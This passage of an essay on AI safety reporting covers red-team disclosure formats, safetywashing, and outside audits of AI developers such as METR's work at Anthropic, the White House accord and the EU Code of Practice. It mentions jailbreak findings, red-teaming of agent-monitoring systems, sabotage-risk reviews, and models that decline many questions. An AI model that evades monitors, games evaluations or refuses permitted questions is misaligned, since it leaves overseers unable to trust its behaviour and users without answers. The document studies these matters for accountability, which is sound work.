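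No single format will suit every product. A laboratory, for example, has no use for a section on refunds. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, looked at the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Almost all had a model card, but the safety sections often only warned that the model might produce harmful content, without describing a test or a failure. The researchers want cards to disclose which other models shaped the one described, since a model trained on another's answers may inherit its refusals, though the furniture shop would have little use for that information.

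A standard report could have a short core for all products, covering the version, safeguards, attempt budget, success rule and results, plus extra sections for each kind of product. Longpre and colleagues' form works similarly, showing further questions only when earlier answers make them relevant.

The hardest objection to answer is that fuller reports would burden small organisations, which Staufer and colleagues accept. Longpre and colleagues expect large companies to find it easier to connect their systems to a shared format. In the invented record, people read 340 transcripts. At three minutes each, that takes 17 hours, which a small firm can manage before a launch but not after every weekly update. The model's developer could reduce the burden by documenting the model once for all its customers, so that each firm describes only its own tools, instructions and tests.

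Confidential review takes far more work. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate 40 to 60 hours of expert time per paper and would start with at most five papers a year, so this kind of review makes sense only for claims with serious consequences. *EvalCards* (2025) recommends measuring both how much work a report takes and how well readers understand it. That would help identify fields that take time to fill in but don't help buyers.

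### Safetywashing

Safetywashing means using safety work to make a product look safer than it is, much as greenwashing makes a product look greener than it is. McCaslin and colleagues cite precedents from other industries, including Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests and Merck's concealment of worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx. They hope detailed reporting will prevent similar failures in AI.

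A standard form could also make safetywashing easier, because a completed form looks reassuring whatever it contains. The furniture agent's record is thorough, but it shows that the seller doubled the refund limit two weeks after finding that refund fraud worked. Staufer and colleagues would give full marks for review to a report that admitted it had not been reviewed and justified why. That is a fair way to measure openness, but a buyer might mistake the mark for a safety rating. The labels in the NeurIPS proposal carry the same risk, since "Confidentially Reviewed" would look reassuring on a sales slide even though Vishwarupe and colleagues stress that the conference would not be certifying any model as safe.

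Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming becomes performative unless the organisation tracks what it finds, fixes the important problems and checks that the fixes work. A red-team report should therefore state what the seller did about each serious finding, even if the seller did nothing.

A dishonest seller could also run the test five times with fresh scenarios and publish only the best result. If the attacker can break 15 percent of such scenarios and each run uses 60, the lowest of the five break rates would average about 10 percent. Sellers could make this harder by registering the test with an outsider beforehand, and STREAM already includes a question for developers about this practice.

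### Which proposals anyone has adopted

As of early December 2026, no developer seems to have announced that it follows STREAM or Audit Cards, and NeurIPS doesn't seem to have adopted the disclosure tiers. Individual developers already report some of the proposed details, such as the tested version, but each decides for itself what to include.

The standard flaw report has the most support. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face and established security organisations helped develop it, and Longpre and colleagues report that several of the organisations involved have committed to connecting their systems to it. A demonstration version is online. Masters and colleagues have released software for storing and re-grading transcripts, and 21 example records, but they produced these examples themselves, so the records are not evidence that developers have adopted the format.

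Governments have so far mostly offered advice. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test and document its methods. It is part of a series that includes posts from EU, French and Singaporean bodies.

Other projects don't depend on developers agreeing to a new form. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a shared, machine-readable format that records who produced a result, which model they tested and whether they accessed it through a hosted API. According to EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers*, the project behind *Evaluation Cards* puts whatever a developer has published into a standard record beside its competitors' records and marks any details the developer didn't disclose.

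## Outside auditors: who checks the claims and on what terms

A seller can fill in every line of a standard red-team report and still get some wrong, or leave out a test that went badly. Buyers can't tell because the seller keeps the underlying records private, but an auditor who read those records could. For example, an auditor with the logs of the bug bounty that Anthropic cited for Fable 5 could have seen that nearly all the attempts were against Opus 4.8 and asked Anthropic to say so in the launch post.

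An auditor needs more than this kind of access to be trustworthy. It also needs independence, since an auditor that relies on the company for next year's income has a reason to overlook problems, and the freedom to publish, since buyers learn nothing from a bad finding that is kept private. It must be competent, because a weak tester will find little wrong with any model. And it has to repeat the audit, because the model, its filters and the attacks on it keep changing.

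Most outside checks lack at least one of these. GAO's investigators worked for Congress and wrote their own report, but they tested each chatbot once, with the same access as any subscriber. The contractors who attacked Fable 5 worked more closely with its developer, Anthropic, but buyers know their results mainly through the company's system card.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which outside experts use secure access to private information to verify a developer's safety claims. The paper criticizes most outside assessments today for relying on public documents and products. Those documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or let readers judge whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. Developers that grant deeper access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public never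 sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. For example, buyers know about the US government's tests of Fable 5's safeguards only from Anthropic's brief summary.

To let readers know how much an audit can support, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditors can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly one system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
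| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

No audit that a company can buy today would rule out a determined fraud. That matters less for red-team results than it may seem, because most of the misleading results in earlier sections came from honest documents that left something out. An AAL-1 auditor who compared the test records for o1 with OpenAI's system card could probably have noticed that some scores came from an earlier checkpoint.

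Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to come with its assumptions and to expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. A developer that replaced a safety classifier could then no longer cite an audit of the old one. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and other organisations that test AI systems or certify products, so their employers might gain from such a rule. That is a reason to want other people to write the standards, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

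### METR's terms at Anthropic

The closest thing to such an audit so far is METR's work at Anthropic. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

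METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. These include customer data, confidential legal advice and details of model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

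That last right is valuable because if the auditor can only stay silent, readers can't tell whether a redacted paragraph contained a customer's name or the worst result in the study.

METR's first large report appeared three weeks later, under different terms. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from it. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. The terms may have differed because the work began in August, two months before the announcement. But anyone who had read about narrow categories in October would have expected Anthropic's right to redact to be much more limited.

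### What METR found, and what Anthropic removed

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR spent eleven weeks on the study with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. They also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up.

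Outsiders can follow part of the reasoning. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark scores, and estimated that the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Readers can see from these figures how much the estimate depends on METR's choices.

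METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take that evidence largely on trust. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed.

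Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers from this that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. A second team with the same access might have interpreted it differently.

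A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the full report or the missing information because it was commercially sensitive. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White added. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since a public account of how to speed up AI research could worsen the race it worries about. But Anthropic could let a second auditor see the same evidence in confidence, which would test METR's interpretation without publishing anything.

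Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why this matters for judging auditors as well as companies. Cotra works for METR but was giving a personal view, some weeks before the report. If an auditor publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether the investigation was good, and a company can get away with choosing a friendly auditor. Cotra writes that outsiders will have to trust that an auditor isn't lying, but they shouldn't also have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions.

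### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. Brinsa describes the difference in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a more than twofold speed-up was plausible.

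From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording, "less than two", was therefore accurate on that measure, but a reader would probably have imagined something like 1.3 or 1.5. METR thought the report had understated the acceleration and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected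 from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Nobody outside the company could have found this without seeing both versions of the report. A red-team result can have the same problem, for example if a developer writes that a jailbreak "rarely" worked when its internal records include a number.

METR had found a smaller error of this type before. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, which had relied partly on a staff survey about using the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and vague answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the report didn't support its conclusion that the risk was very low, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

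Both times, METR faulted Anthropic's reasoning but endorsed its verdict on catastrophic risk. One would expect this from a compliant auditor, but also from an honest one if the risk really was low. The published criticism is stronger evidence for METR's independence than the agreement is against it, because an auditor anxious to please would have had little reason to mention the miscounted answer.

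### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rivals can also check each other and have no reason to be lenient. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models through the API, and both published their results on 27 August. Each relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that the other's tests could run.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's models, or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's when the two conflicted, but did worse than o3 on some jailbreak tests. When OpenAI tested how often models made up facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more of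 them and got more wrong.

Both companies warned readers against using the results as a direct comparison. Each knew how to prompt its own models much better than the other's, knew its own models better in general, and had designed its tests around them. A model can look worse on a rival's test because the rival doesn't know how to set it up. Because the safeguards were relaxed, neither set of results describes what a customer would have used.

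The age of the models was another problem for buyers. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August, so ChatGPT's default model had already changed when the results for GPT-4o came out. The cross-tests had highly competent testers with fairly good access to the models. Their independence is harder to judge, because a rival gains from finding flaws but may also go easy on a company that will soon be testing it in return.

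### The White House accord

Several large developers will soon have to name an outside auditor or explain why they haven't. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). In its October announcement, Anthropic said the accord includes a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". The White House set the dates on 3 December. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

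Internal controls are a company's own procedures for making sure staff follow its policies. An auditor normally checks them against a standard, but these companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards exist. The first contracts may therefore let each company decide what its auditor examines, so clean reports on two companies could mean different things.

The phrase "auditors or evaluators" is similarly ambiguous. It could cover an evaluator who tests a model without checking what the company has told its customers, or an auditor who checks the paperwork without attacking the model. A buyer relying on a red-team figure needs both kinds of work. The dates also don't establish whether auditors must examine released products or whether the public will see their reports.

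The accord is voluntary, so missing the deadline wouldn't by itself break a law. But if a company told customers about an outside audit it never had, that would be an ordinary false claim under the FTC's rules.

Vague company policies will make the auditors' work harder. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Seven of the twelve policies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and most used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions such as pausing development. An auditor can't find that a company has broken a promise that it may consider something. (The scores are for what the companies had written down, and their actual practice may be better.)

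### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union has more detailed rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with chemical weapons or large cyberattacks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must evaluate a model for these risks themselves and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it.

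The two main exceptions let a company skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to find any. The second exception is realistic while there are so few qualified evaluators, but a company that didn't want one could also use it by setting terms that no good evaluator would accept.

The Code's updating duties are better for buyers than anything in the accord. A signatory must revise its report on a model when it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance after training the model further or giving it new tools. If the company makes the change itself, it must finish the revision before customers get the new version. For its most capable models, it must also send the EU's AI Office an update at least every six months, unless nothing has changed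 or one of a few other exceptions applies.

Most of this information goes to the AI Office, not to customers. Companies need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive details from it. A German hospital therefore benefits from the Code mainly because a regulator that can impose fines has read the full report. Since the Code is about systemic risks, the hospital will rarely learn from it whether a planted email could make its chatbot leak patient records.

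### Payment, friendship and access

Anthropic doesn't pay METR for this work, so METR doesn't face the classic problem in financial auditing, the threat of losing a client's fees. IT之家 reports that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their staff, though METR discloses on its website that it accepts free access and computing credits. METR also isn't short of money, as its *Updates* page records about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. Commercial firms that companies hire under the accord could easily face the threat of losing fees.

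Auditors can also have social ties to the companies they check. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, and quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. A financial auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also objects that METR is too small and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. The comparison with accountants is fair, but few people understand frontier models and many of them know each other. Excluding everyone with a friend at Anthropic would reduce METR's expertise as well as its conflicts of interest.

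The objection that METR lacks a regulator's authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank can't send its examiners home, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access and could already decline individual requests for information. The British AI Security Institute found partial jailbreaks of Fable 5 in June, and in September Anthropic declined to submit its next model for testing there, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Nobody has shown that the June findings were the reason, but other evaluators will have noticed, and they may become more cautious even if nobody threatens them.

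In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot with several companies, METR acknowledges that it relies on good working relationships with them and designed the process accordingly. It offered participants a "silent exit option", presumably a way to withdraw without publicity, and sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek approval. METR flagged redactions that it judged relevant to its conclusions, but some interesting supporting details were removed without any note.

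Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that companies use standard contracts so they can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and that people wait for a period before moving between auditors and companies. They also suggest that organisations that evaluate AI set up a programme to accredit auditors, and that a non-profit body, with standards approved by the government, be able to revoke the accreditation. Fixing the length of each contract and requiring the company to explain publicly if it ends access early would be just as useful, and would place almost no burden on an honest company.

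### Too few auditors, and more secrets to protect

METR's November assessment gives an idea of how many auditors the industry needs. Repeating it every quarter at each of the six companies in the accord would keep about 13 people busy all year. That many specialists could surely be found, but they would answer only one question, about the speed of research. Questions about weapons, hacking, prompt injection and conversations with people in distress all need different experts, and every major release would need new tests.

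A shortage may push companies towards large consulting firms, which have many staff and long experience of checking procedures but less experience of attacking AI models. Anthropic already works with Accenture, as well as METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An auditor who can't recognise a weak attack will approve red-team results based on one, even with access to every file.

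Every auditor is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March and searched its systems for weaknesses in May. In May they also tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point left open by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. It already limited who could know what, using six levels of confidentiality and code names for the most sensitive projects (METR, 2026).

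These risks justify having auditors work on the company's own equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, so that the data never leaves the building. They aren't a good reason to refuse audits, because a few supervised auditors add little to the risk the company already faces from its own staff and suppliers. Much of what a buyer wants to know isn't secret. An auditor can confirm which snapshot a developer tested and how many attempts the attackers had without learning how to train a model.

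### What "audited" covers

From January, sales teams at several companies may be able to say that an outside auditor has examined their safety practices. Many buyers will assume the auditor has checked the product. METR's best-known report on Anthropic is about how fast the company's research is progressing, and it offers nothing that a customer worried about prompt injection could rely on. METR has also red-teamed the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, spending three weeks on each and finding new weaknesses in both. Those results are more relevant to buyers, but customers don't use the monitoring systems.

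Audits of the right subject can still mislead. METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined the argument that two older models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review. A salesperson could have truthfully put "Reviewed by METR" on a slide without mentioning that limitation.

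An assurance level would help here, just as a severity level is more informative than "no universal jailbreak". A bank that reads "AAL-1, browser agent, snapshot of 14 September, no redactions affecting the conclusions" knows roughly what was audited and how much assurance the audit provides. But nobody yet accredits auditors to award these levels, so for now a company could give itself one.

### Protection for testers nobody invited

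Auditors see only what a company agrees to show them, so buyers also need people who test products without permission. These testers take a legal risk, because many providers' terms restrict benchmarking and a jailbreak attempt usually breaks acceptable-use rules whatever the motive. Even if no company ever sues, a university's lawyers may tell a researcher not to run the tests.

Brundage and colleagues call for safe harbours, legal protections for people who test in good faith. These would cover only testers who follow established best practices, and they shouldn't create a "liability gap" in which nobody is responsible for damage a test causes. They would protect a researcher who reports a jailbreak privately and gives the developer time to respond, but not one who posts working instructions for a weapon.

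The EU's Code already includes a limited version. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or by technical means, against independent evaluators for their tests or findings, as long as the evaluators avoid endangering the public, respect users' data and follow the company's disclosure procedure. But the promise appears in the rules for evaluators to whom the company has given access, so it may not protect someone who has only an ordinary subscription.

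Companies worry that criminals will claim to be researchers, and in a log of requests the two can look identical. Registering testers with the company in advance would solve this, but a company that knows which accounts belong to testers can watch them more closely or give them a stricter filter. GAO avoided this by using covert accounts. Testers could instead register with a government institute, which would confirm their identity only if a company complained. The company would then find out who had tested its product after the results were in.
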